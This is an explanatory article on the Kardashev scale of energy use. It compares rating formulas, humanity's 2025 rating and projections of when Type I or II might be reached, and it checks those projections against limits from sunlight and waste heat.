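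### Why one review rates full sunlight at 1.066

*The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) reviews the signs of technology that astronomers could look for around other stars. It measures power in units of the Sun's output instead of watts. Its formula is K = 2 + (1/10) × log10(P / L), where P is the power a civilisation uses and L is the power of the Sun, 3.828 × 10^26 watts. A civilisation that uses as much power as the Sun emits therefore rates exactly 2.

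To find the rating for all the sunlight that falls on a planet, they work out what fraction of the star's light the planet catches:

1. Seen from the star, the planet is a disc with area πr², where r is the planet's radius.
2. At the planet's distance R, the star's light has spread over a sphere with area 4πR².
3. The planet catches the ratio of the two areas, r² / 4R².

Earth's radius is 6,371 km and its average distance from the Sun is 149.6 million km, so it catches 4.53 × 10^−10 of the Sun's light, or about one part in 2.2 billion. The base-10 logarithm of that fraction is −9.34. Dividing this by 10 and adding 2, the rating for the Sun's full output, gives a rating of 1.066 for the light Earth catches.

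The usual formula gives 1.124 for the same sunlight. Both formulas add 0.1 for each tenfold increase in power, so their ratings always differ by 0.058, the amount by which the Sun's rating on Gray's version exceeds 2.

The review also estimates humanity's power use in 2021 at 19.6 TW and rates it at about 0.67, whereas the usual formula gives 0.729 for the same power use. A reader who compared the two ratings without checking the formulas might conclude that humanity's power use had fallen by almost three quarters.

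In their table, Vidal and colleagues round the Sun's output to 10^26 watts and put Type I at about 10^16 watts. But their formula gives a rating of exactly 1 at 3.8 × 10^16 watts, about 2,000 times humanity's present power use.

The choice of formula can decide whether a civilisation counts as Type I. Mars, which is smaller than Earth and farther from the Sun, intercepts about 2.1 × 10^16 watts of sunlight. A civilisation that used all of it would rate 1.03 by the usual formula and 0.97 by the review's.

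Vidal and colleagues note that modern humanity's rating ranges from 0.55 to 0.76 in the literature because definitions differ slightly. On the usual formula, those ratings correspond to 0.3 TW and 40 TW, and neither is a believable estimate of current energy use. The next table shows how much the rating changes when only the power levels for Types I and II change. Each rating is interpolated linearly between the two levels on a logarithmic scale. Kardashev used no decimals, so the first row extends his scheme.

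| Type I | Type II | Humanity in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^12 W (Kardashev) | 4 × 10^26 W | 1.05 |
| 10^16 W (Sagan and Gray) | 10^26 W | 0.73 |
| 3.8 × 10^16 W (formula of Vidal and colleagues) | 3.8 × 10^26 W | 0.67 |
| 1.7 × 10^17 W (all of Earth's sunlight) | 3.8 × 10^26 W (the Sun) | 0.58 |

The last row is the most literal version of "all the sunlight on the planet, then all the light of the star". It is also the least convenient, because it makes Type I depend on the size and orbit of one particular planet.

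### How little accounting disputes change the rating

The next table rates the main alternative totals for 2025.

| Way of counting the 2025 total | Power | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out fuels used as raw materials | 17.7 TW | 0.725 |
| Direct equivalent method | 18.3 TW | 0.726 |
| Energy Institute's published total | 19.0 TW | 0.728 |
| Substitution method at 40% | 20.5 TW | 0.731 |
| IEA boundary | 20.8 TW | 0.732 |
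| IEA boundary with substitution | 22.2 TW | 0.735 |

The highest total is 25% above the lowest, but the ratings differ by only 0.010. Switching from the usual formula to Vidal and colleagues' formula lowers the rating by almost six times that difference, which is the same effect as dividing humanity's power by 3.8.

Measuring at a different stage of the energy chain matters more. Electricity generation alone, at 3.7 TW, rates 0.657, and useful energy, at 6.6 TW, rates 0.682. Final energy of 12 to 14 TW rates between 0.708 and 0.715. These differences are small, but large compared with the changes the rating is supposed to track. Someone who used primary energy for 2015 and final energy for 2025 would wrongly conclude that humanity's rating had fallen.

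Two decimal places are enough for most purposes. Raising the second decimal by one takes 26% more power, and raising the third by one takes 2.3% more. The 1.7% growth in 2025 raised the rating by only 0.0007. A third decimal helps when tracking one consistent series over time, as in the historical table, but it doesn't show which of two sources has the more accurate total.

### A rating of 0.73 is not 73% of the way

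Humanity rates 0.73 on the Kardashev scale but uses only 0.19% of the power required for Type 1.0, because the scale is logarithmic. Type 1.0 is 10,000 TW, about 525 times the present 19.04 TW. Gray gave the factor as roughly 600 for 2015, so a decade of growth in power use has reduced it slightly.

| Rating | Power | Multiple of humanity's power in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.728 | 19.04 TW | 1 |
| 0.8 | 100 TW | 5.3 |
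| 0.9 | 1,000 TW | 53 |
| 1.0 | 10,000 TW | 525 |

Most of the extra power needed to reach Type 1.0 comes between 0.9 and 1.0. That step would add 9,000 TW, compared with 81 TW for moving from 0.728 to 0.8. A civilisation with half the power of Type 1.0 would rate 0.97.

The 73% means that humanity's power use has covered 7.28 of the ten factors of ten between one megawatt and 10^16 watts. This percentage depends on where the scale starts. If Type 0 were one watt instead of one megawatt, the same power use would cover 13.28 of 16 factors, or 83%.

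Using his higher threshold, all the sunlight Earth receives, Carrigan finds it amazing that Earth is "only four orders of magnitude" from Type I. That gap is small compared with the 13 orders of magnitude between humanity's power use and the Sun's output, but closing it would mean building enough power plants to multiply humanity's power use by 10,000.

### Power used, power available and power for signals

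Writers who use the same formula put different kinds of power into it. The ratings in this section use the power humanity consumes, which is what Kardashev used to define his types and what energy statistics measure.

Other accounts refer to the power *available* to a civilisation. Nielsen quotes the physicist Michio Kaku, who describes Type I civilisations as using all the sunlight that strikes their planet and perhaps controlling volcanoes, weather and earthquakes. The scale cannot measure availability alone. Earth received about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight in the Stone Age too, so every human society in history would then rate 1.12.

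Counting energy sources other than sunlight makes the available power harder to define. Centauri Dreams describes Type I as using roughly all the energy available from the home planet, including sunlight, fossil fuels, wind, tides and nuclear energy. Sunlight arrives at a rate that can be measured in watts, but coal and uranium are stocks, measured in joules. The power they supply depends on how quickly people use them, so "all the available energy" has no single value in watts.

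Sagan defined Type 1.0 as a civilisation using 10^16 watts for interstellar communication, and daviddarling.info also defines the types by the power a civilisation can muster for that purpose. Yet Sagan rated humanity at 0.7, which corresponds to 10^13 watts, about the world's whole energy use in 1973. The radar of the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, which Lemarchand lists among Earth's most powerful transmissions, had a power of about a megawatt, which would have given humanity a rating of 0 if only transmitter power counted.

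Sagan may have meant the power that a civilisation could divert to signalling. Rating a civilisation this way still requires a guess about how much it could spare. If humanity could divert a tenth of its total power, it would rate 0.63. Gray avoided the problem by defining the scale to count all power, whatever its purpose.

The distinction matters when using a rating to judge whether a civilisation could be detected. A civilisation that broadcasts with 10^15 watts has a rating of at least 0.9, and higher if it uses power for anything else. But Gray calculated that a transmitter aimed at one star at a time through a 500-metre dish needs only about 10^8 watts, a tenth of the output of a large power plant. Humanity could do that now, although astronomers at the other end would receive the signal only while the beam pointed at them.

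### A star's energy or an equal amount

Kardashev's definitions leave open whether the source of the energy matters. He defines Type II by a source, as a civilisation capable of harnessing "the energy radiated by its own star", and Type III by an amount, as one with "energy on the scale of its own galaxy". Nielsen points out that these are different measures.

Suppose a civilisation produced 4 × 10^26 watts entirely by fusing hydrogen from giant planets. Its power output would make it Type II, with a rating of 2.06. But it would not qualify on a strict reading of Kardashev's definition, because none of the energy came from its star's radiation.

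The opposite case is more likely to matter, since stars differ so much in brightness. Many red dwarfs emit a thousandth of the Sun's power or less. A civilisation that surrounded such a star with a Dyson swarm and captured all of its light would fit Kardashev's description of Type II. If the star emitted a thousandth of the Sun's power, or 3.8 × 10^23 watts, the civilisation would rate only 1.76. A civilisation around a star a thousand times as bright as the Sun could rate 2.06 by capturing 0.1% of the light.

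The decimal formula measures only how much power a civilisation uses, so a joule from coal counts the same as a joule from a solar panel. Humanity can therefore have a rating of 0.728 even though fossil fuels supply 86% of its energy. Nielsen prefers fixed power levels because a definition in terms of "its own star" sets a different threshold for each civilisation.

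## Projecting when humanity would reach Type I or Type II

To forecast when humanity will become a Type I civilisation, you need its present power use, the power that counts as Type I, and a growth rate. Humanity used between 18 and 22 TW in 2025 by any usual definition, and the threshold is a matter of choice. The growth rate has the largest effect on the date, and nobody knows what it will be over several centuries.

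### The waiting time at constant growth

If power use starts at P0 and grows by a constant fraction r each year, it reaches P = P0 × (1 + r)^t after t years. Solving for t takes three steps:

1. Divide both sides by P0, which gives P / P0 = (1 + r)^t.
2. Take the natural logarithm (ln) of both sides. This turns the exponent into a multiplier: ln(P / P0) = t × ln(1 + r).
3. Divide by ln(1 + r), which gives **t = ln(P / P0) / ln(1 + r)**.

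Type 1.0 on the decimal scale is 10,000 TW, or 525 times the 19.04 TW of 2025. If power use keeps growing at 1.4% a year, the average for the last decade, humanity would reach it in about 450 years, which is ln(525) divided by ln(1.014), or 6.264 / 0.0139. Type 2.0 is 10^26 watts, which raises the first logarithm to 29.29 and the time to about 2,110 years. Entering the rate as 1.4 instead of 0.014 would wrongly give seven years for Type 1.0.

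| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Years to Type 1.0 | Date | Years to Type 2.0 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Illustration | 1,255 | 3280 | 5,870 | 7900 |
| 1.0% | Kardashev's assumption | 630 | 2655 | 2,940 | 4970 |
| 1.4% | Average for 2015–2025 | 450 | 2475 | 2,110 | 4130 |
| 1.9% | Average for 1820–2019 | 335 | 2360 | 1,560 | 3580 |
| 2.3% | Average for 1900–2019 | 275 | 2300 | 1,290 | 3310 |
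| 3.0% | Kaku's assumption | 210 | 2235 | 990 | 3020 |
| 4.1% | Average for 1950–1973 | 155 | 2180 | 730 | 2750 |

The historical averages in the table range from 1.4% to 4.1%, and these two rates give dates for Type 1.0 that are almost 300 years apart. Even a drop in growth from 1.4% to 1.3% delays Type 1.0 by 35 years and Type 2.0 by 160.

The starting figure matters much less. Using 22 TW instead of 18 TW brings Type 1.0 forward by 14 years at 1.4% growth. The threshold matters more, because defining Type I as all the sunlight that Earth intercepts delays it by about 200 years. Humanity has already passed Kardashev's original Type I threshold of 4 TW.

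If humanity's power use grows at a constant rate, it doubles at regular intervals. Humanity would reach Type 1.0 after nine doublings and Type 2.0 after 42, so Type 2.0 would take less than five times as long to reach, even though it requires ten billion times as much power.

A reader of Centauri Dreams asked why a civilisation at 73% of Type I should still need 350 to 400 years to get there. If power use grows at a constant annual rate r, the Kardashev rating rises by log10(1 + r) / 10 each year. At 1.4% growth, the rating rises by 0.0006 a year, so closing the remaining gap of 0.272 to Type I takes 450 years.

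The formula doesn't apply if humanity adds a constant number of terawatts each year. Since 1965 the increase has averaged 0.24 TW a year, and at that pace Type 1.0 would take about 41,600 years. The two kinds of growth are hard to tell apart for decades:

| Year | Adding 0.24 TW a year | Growing 1.4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2060 | 27 TW (K = 0.744) | 31 TW (K = 0.749) |
| 2100 | 37 TW (K = 0.757) | 54 TW (K = 0.773) |
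| Type 1.0 | About 41,600 years away | About 450 years away |

### Kardashev's 1%

Kardashev assumed that power use would grow 1% a year and calculated that humanity would reach Type II in 3,200 years and Type III in 5,800. Both figures match the formula, which gives 3,240 years for his Type II, at 10^14 times the power of his Type I, and 5,785 years for his Type III, at 10^25 times the power of Type I.

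At 1% a year, Kardashev's 1964 figure of 4 TW would have grown to 7.3 TW by 2025. Actual power use was 2.6 times that. Part of the gap comes from his low starting figure, since traded energy was already 4.9 TW in 1965, but even 4.9 TW growing at 1% a year would have reached only 8.9 TW. Growth from 1965 to 2025 averaged 2.3% a year.

Power use has grown faster over the past six decades than the 1% a year Kardashev assumed, but this has hardly changed his projected date for Type II. If it now grew at 1% a year from 19.04 TW, humanity would reach Type II around the year 5110 instead of 5200.

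Kardashev chose 1% annual growth as a deliberately cautious figure for the very long run, not as a near-term forecast. Gurovich (2026), in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, points out that the 1964 paper also cites a projection of 3% to 4% a year for the following sixty years, from a 1948 book by Putnam. Actual growth since 1964 has been between the two rates.

His date for Type III leaves about 2,550 years to expand from one star to a whole galaxy. Light would cross only about a fortieth of the Milky Way in that time, and no growth rate can change that limit.

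### Published dates for Type I

Rearranging the formula also gives the growth rate that a forecast requires, r = (P / P0)^(1/t) − 1. This rate allows comparison between forecasts made with very different methods.

#### Kaku's 100 to 200 years

Michio Kaku has written that humanity will reach Type I in 100 to 200 years if its power use grows by about 3% a year. At that rate, starting from the 2025 level, it would take 210 years, just outside his range. Reaching Type I in 100 years would require growth of 6.5% a year, well above the 4.1% of the post-war boom. Kaku has also described Type I as using all the sunlight that strikes the planet, which would take about 310 years to reach at 3%.

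His later dates do not follow from the same growth rate. Steady 3% growth would reach Type 2.0 in about 1,000 years, but he estimates "a few thousand". For Type III he estimates 100,000 to a million years, which leaves time to cross the galaxy.

#### A model with a fossil fuel phase-out

Kaku's figures appear in a review of earlier forecasts by Jiang, Feng and colleagues, in *Avoiding the Great Filter*, a preprint from March 2022. It also cites Namboodiripad and Nimal, who in 2021 put Type I in 2347. That date requires average growth of just under 2% a year from now. Jiang and colleagues considered this too simple and too optimistic because it took no account of practical limits, and they modelled each energy source separately using IEA data from 1971 onwards:

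- *Fossil fuels* keep growing until 2030, then fall to 1% of their 2030 level by 2050, in line with a target of net-zero carbon dioxide emissions. The yearly decline starts at 2% and reaches 39%.
- *Renewables* grow by 2.17% a year, their average from 1971 to 2018.
- *Nuclear power* grows by 2.47% a year, from the IEA's most favourable outlook at the time. Its growth had averaged only 0.55% a year between 1998 and 2017.

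The model reaches 10^16 watts in 2371. That date and the model's growth rates imply that nuclear and renewable energy together supplied about 3.5 TW in 2018 and would supply only about 7 TW by 2050. Because fossil fuels would be almost gone by then, humanity's total power use would fall by more than 60% from its present 19 TW, and its Kardashev rating would drop to about 0.69. Power use would not return to its present level until the 2090s.

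A total of 7 TW is less extreme than it sounds, because an all-electric world could provide today's services with around 8 TW. But it would not be enough to support a larger population or let poorer countries use more power. The total is this low because, in the model, fossil fuel use collapses but its replacements don't grow any faster. Renewable electricity generation grew by 9% in 2025.

After 2050 the assumptions become generous. Power use has to grow by almost 2.3% a year for more than three centuries, and by 2371 about half of it is nuclear. That half would take around 1.8 million one-gigawatt reactors, while today's nuclear capacity is equivalent to about 400. If nuclear power grew by 0.55% a year instead, humanity would reach Type 1.0 in about 2404, almost entirely on renewables. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that 2371 is probably on the early side.

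#### A machine-learning forecast for 2060

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *2060*, forecast the rating for a year much closer to the present. They trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on data from 66 countries. Its inputs were economic, population and climate variables. The procedure had three stages:

1. The model learned how a country's energy use depends on these variables. GDP had by far the most influence, 6.4 times as much as population.
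2. Published projections of GDP, population and climate then gave a forecast for 42 major countries.
3. A second model, which extends past trends in a time series, estimated these countries' share of world energy use. The share falls from 77% in 2021 to 73% in 2060.

The result is 928 to 940 EJ in 2060, or 29.4 to 29.8 TW. The upper end corresponds to the published rating of 0.7474, and the lower end to 0.7469. Reaching 29.8 TW would take growth of 1.3% a year from 2025, close to the pace of the last decade.

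The 12 EJ range covers different climate and development scenarios but is much too narrow to represent the full uncertainty. The estimate of the 42 countries' share alone has a relative uncertainty of 50% by around 2045. The model reproduced withheld data very well (R² = 0.991), but those data came from the period it was trained on, and forecasting four decades ahead is harder. A random forest also cannot predict a value above the highest in its training data, which could make the forecast too low for the largest energy users.

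Zhang and colleagues project that humanity will reach a rating of 0.7534, or 34 TW, in 2100 if present trends continue. If fusion power arrives around 2060 and has the same effect as the last industrial revolution, they project 0.7719, or 52 TW. Power use in the fusion case grows only 1.4% a year after 2060, which is fast only compared with the other case, where growth slows to 0.3%.

They also criticise an earlier study, apparently the one that gave 2347, for fitting a straight line to the rating instead of to energy use. A straight line in K means that power grows exponentially. In their own forecast, energy use rises in a nearly straight line, so K rises more and more slowly. They conclude that reaching Type I may take millennia on the present course.

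### Does the record rule out exponential growth?

The subtitle of Gurovich's paper announces a "statistical falsification of exponential energy growth". It uses 60 yearly totals, from 1965 to 2024, taken from Our World in Data, and compares three models:

| Model | Best fit | Share of variation explained (R²) | Date for Type II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, rate fixed at 1% | None, since the rate is fixed | Very poor fit | About 5188 |
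| Exponential, rate free | 2.01% a year | 0.987 | About 3547 |
| Straight line | 0.244 TW a year | 0.987 | In 1.6 × 10^15 years |

The 1% curve fits badly, with squared errors that add up to more than a hundred times those of the straight line. To estimate the free rate, Gurovich used a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which tries many possible values and keeps them in proportion to how well they explain the data. It gave a 95% range of 1.94% to 2.08%. Gurovich warns that this range is too narrow, because the method treats each year as independent, while good and bad years tend to cluster.

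The paper compares the other two models using the Widely Applicable Information Criterion, which estimates how well a model would predict new data. The straight line scored better by 5.5 points, but the standard error was about 18, so the paper concludes that the data are not enough to distinguish a straight line from exponential growth at 2%.

Rejecting a 1% curve therefore rules out only that rate, which Kardashev had never offered as a forecast for those decades, and not exponential growth in general. The paper's comparison does not support its later claim that "observed energy growth is sub-exponential".

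The paper's more relevant evidence is that yearly changes are not symmetrical, with large falls more common than a simple random process would produce. A year of fast growth also tends to follow another. These results count against a model in which each year's growth is an independent draw around a constant average, but the long-run trend could still be exponential. The paper's further objection, that energy use fell in 2009 and 2020 but an exponential curve can never fall, applies equally to a rising straight line.

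Growth has slowed, which is the stronger reason to doubt a constant rate. The totals in the paper rose by an average of 2.4% a year, but the best exponential fit has a rate of 2.0%, because a fit in terawatts gives most weight to the large recent totals. Growth over the last decade was slower still, at 1.4%. If growth continued from 2025 at the fitted rate, humanity would reach Type 1.0 almost 140 years earlier than at the last decade's rate.

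#### A problem with the data

Gurovich describes the paper's data as direct physical output, without fossil fuel equivalents. But the paper's total for 2024, 20.16 TW, is closer to the Energy Institute's total by substitution (about 20.0 TW) than to its total by physical energy content (18.73 TW). Gurovich seems to have used substitution figures, which Our World in Data published until August 2026.

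Its check against the substitution method also contains a mistake. The paper puts the 1965 total at 7.66 TW by that method, compared with 4.95 TW in the main data. At 40% efficiency, that gap would require about 16,000 TWh of non-fossil electricity in 1965, more than the world generated from non-fossil sources in 2025. The 1% curve fails with any of these series, but the mistake means the check provides no real support.

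#### The conundrum and the proposed scale

The "conundrum" is that neither surviving model gives a believable route to Type II. The linear model would take about 120,000 times the age of the universe to get there. The exponential model would take about 1,600 years (one passage gives 3,500, apparently confusing the calendar date with the wait), but Gurovich rules it out because waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable first. Gurovich suggests that this is why astronomers have found no confirmed Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that would capture most of a star's light.

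An absurdly long wait is not a contradiction, however, because a civilisation whose power use grows linearly may never reach Type II. The paper accepts that sixty years of data from one planet are weak evidence about others. It cites work by Haqq-Misra and colleagues, who built ten scenarios for the next thousand years of human technology. Growth continues in only four, while three are stable, two have collapsed and one oscillates.

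To resolve this problem, Gurovich proposes replacing power with the ratio B = P / H, where P is the world's power use and H is the number of hashes the Bitcoin network calculates per second. A hash is a short calculation that Bitcoin's computers repeat as they compete to add the next entries to its ledger. B is measured in joules per hash, a unit Gurovich calls the KarNak, after Kardashev and Bitcoin's creator, Nakamoto.

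For 2024, dividing 20.16 × 10^12 watts by 6.2 × 10^20 hashes per second gives a B of about 3 × 10^−8 joules per hash. In 2009, B was about 10^14 times higher. A civilisation counts as Type II on this scale when B approaches the minimum energy that physics allows for a hash. That minimum comes from the Landauer limit, the least heat a computer must release to erase one bit of information.

The scale is meant to address a weakness of ratings in watts, which do not measure what the energy achieves. But B does not measure efficiency, because its numerator includes all the energy humanity uses, and Bitcoin uses only a small part of it. If miners bought twice as many identical machines, B would almost halve, although no computer had become more efficient. If people lost interest in Bitcoin, B would rise and the civilisation would appear to regress.

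Reaching Type II on this scale would also require humanity to use almost all its power to calculate hashes, because B cannot otherwise approach the physical minimum. That would leave next to nothing for food, heat or transport. Gurovich accepts that the choice of Bitcoin is a modelling decision and that other measures of computing would give different results.

### Official energy scenarios

Energy agencies look only a few decades ahead, but they model the economy and the energy system in far more detail. The IEA published its *World Energy Outlook 2026* on 19 November. Its three main scenarios are:

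- *Current Policies*, which includes only laws and measures already in force.
- *Stated Policies*, which adds firmly developed policies that are not yet in force.
- *Net Zero Emissions by 2050*, which starts from a climate target and works backwards to what would achieve it.

None of them is a forecast. The new edition appeared during a severe disruption of oil and gas shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, but Evans (2026), in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*, reports that its main scenarios changed little from the 2025 edition. The growth rates in that edition are therefore still a reasonable guide.

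The IEA's *Expanding the world we know* projects that final energy consumption will grow by about 1.3% a year over the next decade under Current Policies. Its *Stepping up the pace of change?* projects growth of 1% a year to 2035 under Stated Policies. The next table applies these rates to the IEA's figure for total energy supply in 2025. Doing so probably overstates the 2035 totals, because electrification reduces the losses between primary and final energy.

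| | Growth per year | Power | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA total for 2025 | – | 20.8 TW | 0.732 |
| Stated Policies, 2035 | 1.0% | 23.0 TW | 0.736 |
| Current Policies, 2035 | 1.3% | 23.7 TW | 0.737 |

Growth looks slower still over a longer period. Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* compares scenarios from the IEA, oil companies and other forecasters. In all of them except Current Policies, primary energy demand grows by well under 1% a year to 2050, and in four it falls. Growth of 1% a year would take the IEA's total to 26.7 TW in 2050, a Kardashev rating of 0.743, so nearly all of the scenarios end below that.

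The International Energy Forum's *Outlooks Comparison Report 2026* describes a "substantial contraction in overall energy use" by 2050 in the Net Zero scenario. If the contraction were a fifth, for illustration, the total would be 16.6 TW and the rating 0.722. Humanity would move down the scale even though its equipment would be cleaner and more efficient. According to Evans, the 2026 outlook partly addresses this by focusing on useful energy for the first time. Cooling accounts for 40% of the growth in useful energy over the next decade.

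The Hormuz crisis shows how little events change a Kardashev rating. World Nuclear News' *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026) reports that the disruption has kept 60 billion cubic metres of Gulf gas and 2.8 billion barrels of oil off the market. That is about 17 EJ by the Energy Institute's conversion factors. Removing all of it from one year's supply would have lowered average power by 0.54 TW and the rating by 0.001.

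The new outlook also makes the nuclear growth assumed for the 2371 date look less ambitious, at least for now. Nuclear capacity rises from 420 GW in 2024 to 825 GW in 2050 under Current Policies, 886 GW under Stated Policies and 1,203 GW under Net Zero. That is growth of 2.6%, 2.9% and 4.1% a year, all faster than the 2.47% that Jiang and colleagues treated as ideal. But the 2371 date depends on that growth continuing for another three centuries.

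### Faster growth through automation

The IEA says all its scenarios start from the same assumptions about GDP and population, so none of them covers a case in which artificial intelligence greatly accelerates economic growth.

The argument for such an acceleration is that a shortage of workers limits how fast people can build things. If AI systems and robots could do most work, including making more robots and power stations, the workforce could grow along with output. If this raised growth in power use to 10% a year, humanity would reach Type 1.0 in 66 years. At 30% a year, it would take 24 years. Both rates are illustrative and far outside the historical record.

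Such growth would have to last, because a decade at 10% followed by a return to 1.4% would bring Type 1.0 forward by only about 60 years. If growth stayed at 10% a year, humanity would add about 900 TW of power use in the final year before Type 1.0, or 48 times what it uses today. Mines, factories, land and permits could all slow construction on that scale, even if labour were unlimited.

Faster economic growth doesn't necessarily mean equally fast growth in energy use. Over the last decade, the world economy grew by 2.7% a year, while energy supply grew by 1.4%. AI could widen that gap by making equipment more efficient, or narrow it by creating new uses for energy.

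AI's direct effect on the world total is still small. The IEA projects that data centres' electricity use will rise to 108 GW by 2030, a rise that would add about 0.13 TW of primary energy. The world total would rise by 1.2 TW over the same five years at its usual pace. But data centres' electricity use would be growing by 14% a year, and a small part of the total that keeps growing that fast eventually makes up most of it. If the rate somehow continued after 2030, data centres alone would draw 19 TW by the late 2060s.

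## Checking a projection against sunlight and waste heat

The growth formula lets power use rise forever, but a planet limits it in two ways. Only part of the sunlight reaches the ground, and the surface warms as people release more heat on it. Both limits matter at or below 10,000 TW, the power use of a Type 1.0 civilization.

### Why energy use ends as heat

Nearly all the energy in the coal that powers a lamp ends up as heat, and the same is true of most other uses. Brakes and air resistance turn a car's motion into heat, and computer chips do the same with nearly all their electricity. The exceptions are small, such as the energy stored in plastics and the light that escapes into space.

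In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2025) start from the second law of thermodynamics. If a machine turns a fraction η of its energy E into work, it gives off waste heat Q = (1 − η)E. For a heat engine, η cannot exceed 1 − Tc/Th, where Th is the temperature of the heat source and Tc is that of the surroundings, both in kelvins. With steam at 600 °C and a river at 20 °C, the limit is 66%.

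That formula covers only the energy lost during conversion, which they put at half or more of the energy used worldwide. They then treat all the energy used as heat, which is reasonable for a whole planet because the energy that does work also becomes heat. They quote the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who wrote in 1969 that "All the energy used by man is transformed into heat". Budyko expected this heat to rival sunlight in less than 200 years, which would have required energy use to grow by about 5% a year.

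Spread over Earth's surface area of 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, 19.04 TW averages 0.037 watts per square metre (W/m²). Radioactive decay inside the planet supplies about twice as much. Balbi and Lingam use a 2023 estimate of 2.7 W/m² for the forcing from human greenhouse gases, meaning the extra energy those gases trap. That is about 70 times the heat from energy use, and the gap is probably a little wider now because greenhouse gas concentrations have kept rising.

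Humanity adds slightly less than 19 TW of heat. A stricter count leaves out fuels used as raw materials, as well as wind, hydro and biomass, whose energy came from recent sunlight. It uses gross heating values for the rest, since the water vapour from burning fuel eventually condenses. The result is about 17.3 TW, or 0.034 W/m².

At 10^16 watts the flux would be 19.6 W/m², seven times the greenhouse forcing.

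### The warming from a given flux

A simple radiation balance gives a rough temperature for each flux:

1. Sunlight delivers 1,360 W/m² to a surface that faces the Sun. Earth intercepts it as a disc but has four times the area of that disc, so the average is 340 W/m².
2. Earth reflects about 30% of this, a fraction called its albedo, and absorbs 238 W/m².
3. A surface at absolute temperature T radiates σT⁴, where σ is 5.67 × 10^−8. At Earth's average of 288 kelvins (15 °C), that is 390 W/m².
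4. The atmosphere returns part of this to the ground. Only a fraction τ counts as lost, and the balance requires τ = 238/390 = 0.61.
5. With waste heat Q, the balance becomes 238 + Q = τσT⁴. Dividing it by the balance without Q removes τ and σ, which leaves (T/288)⁴ = 1 + Q/238.

The warming is therefore ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]. For small fluxes it is about 0.3 °C for each W/m².

This equation assumes that neither the albedo nor the atmosphere changes as the planet warms. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground. Climate scientists' usual central estimate is 3 °C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.9 W/m². The last column of the table therefore uses 0.77 °C for each W/m².

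| Power released as new heat | Flux | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.04 TW (2025) | 0.037 W/m² | 0.01 °C | 0.03 °C |
| 100 TW | 0.20 W/m² | 0.06 °C | 0.15 °C |
| 1,000 TW | 2.0 W/m² | 0.6 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 10,000 TW (Type 1.0) | 19.6 W/m² | 5.8 °C | 15 °C |
| 170,000 TW (equal to insolation) | 333 W/m² | 70 °C | Outside the range of the estimate |

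The 15 °C is uncertain, because it extends an estimate for about 4 W/m² to a flux five times as large.

Balbi and Lingam checked the simple equation against climate simulations for 2100. They entered 1.2 W/m², the waste heat projected for the continental United States and western Europe, and got 0.36 °C of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C for those regions. They call this good agreement, but the comparison is a weak test of the global equation because winds carry much of a region's heat elsewhere, which reduces the simulated warming there.

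Waste heat stops warming the planet when the energy use stops, but carbon dioxide from burning fuel stays in the air for centuries.

### Energy sources that add heat

The source of the energy decides how much of it is new heat for the planet.

| Source | Heat added to Earth |
|---|---|
| Coal, oil and gas | All of it, besides the greenhouse effect |
| Nuclear fission and fusion | All of it, including the heat that power plants discard |
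| Solar power beamed from space | All the power that arrives, if the light would have missed Earth |
| Wind, hydro and sustainably grown biomass | Almost none, since sunlight had already supplied the energy |
| Solar panels on the ground | Only the extra sunlight they absorb |

Fusion would therefore do nothing about waste heat, even though it emits no carbon dioxide.

The heat that solar panels add to the planet depends on the ground they cover. Suppose 100 units of sunlight fall on pale sand, which reflects 35 and absorbs 65. A panel over the sand reflects 10 units and absorbs 90, turning 20 into electricity and 70 into heat. The electricity also becomes heat in the city that uses it, so the total is 90 units, 25 more than the bare sand absorbed. A nuclear plant at 33% efficiency would add about 60 units for the same electricity. If the ground is dark and already reflects only 10 units,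 the panel adds no heat to the planet but moves 20 units from the site to the city.

Balbi and Lingam derive a general formula for the heat added by solar panels as a multiple of the power obtained. The ratio is (A − A_s)/(1 − A_s), where A is the planet's albedo and A_s is the panels' albedo. For perfectly black panels this ratio is 0.3, so solar power adds 30% as much heat as the same power from nuclear or fossil fuel. But Balbi and Lingam count all the light a panel absorbs as usable power. At 20% efficiency, black panels would add 1.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity. Balbi and Lingam also use the whole planet's albedo, which comes largely from clouds, although panels change only the albedo of the ground they cover.

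Perfect panels covering the entire planet would supply 1.7 × 10^17 watts, a rating of 1.12. They would leave no sunlight for plants, and absorbing the sunlight that Earth now reflects would warm the surface by about 27 °C, ignoring climate feedbacks.

### How much sunlight panels could collect

A realistic estimate has to subtract sunlight blocked by clouds, sunlight that falls on oceans or on land used for other purposes, and conversion losses. The next table assumes that about 54% of the sunlight at the top of the atmosphere reaches the surface, which is close to standard estimates. The last four steps are illustrative assumptions, and they are generous about how much land is available.

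| Step | Power remaining |
|---|---|
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts | 170,000 TW |
| Reaches the surface through air and clouds (54%) | 92,000 TW |
| Falls on land (29%) | 27,000 TW |
| Falls on solar parks (10% of land) | 2,700 TW |
| Hits a panel instead of the gaps between rows (50%) | 1,300 TW |
| Becomes electricity (20%) | 270 TW |
| Reaches users after storage and grid losses (90%) | 240 TW |

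Ten per cent of the land is about 15 million square kilometres, roughly the area of the world's cropland. Solar parks covering that much land would still produce 30 times the roughly 8 TW of electricity that could provide today's services, giving a rating of 0.84. Even if all the parks stood on pale sand, they would add under 0.7 W/m² of heat.

Type 1.0 needs 10,000 TW, over 40 times as much. Panels at 20% efficiency would generate about 5,300 TW if they covered all the land on Earth, including farms, forests and Antarctica. Reaching 10,000 TW with these panels would take more than half the planet's surface, much of it ocean. Reaching it on land alone would take panels with 37% efficiency covering all of that land.

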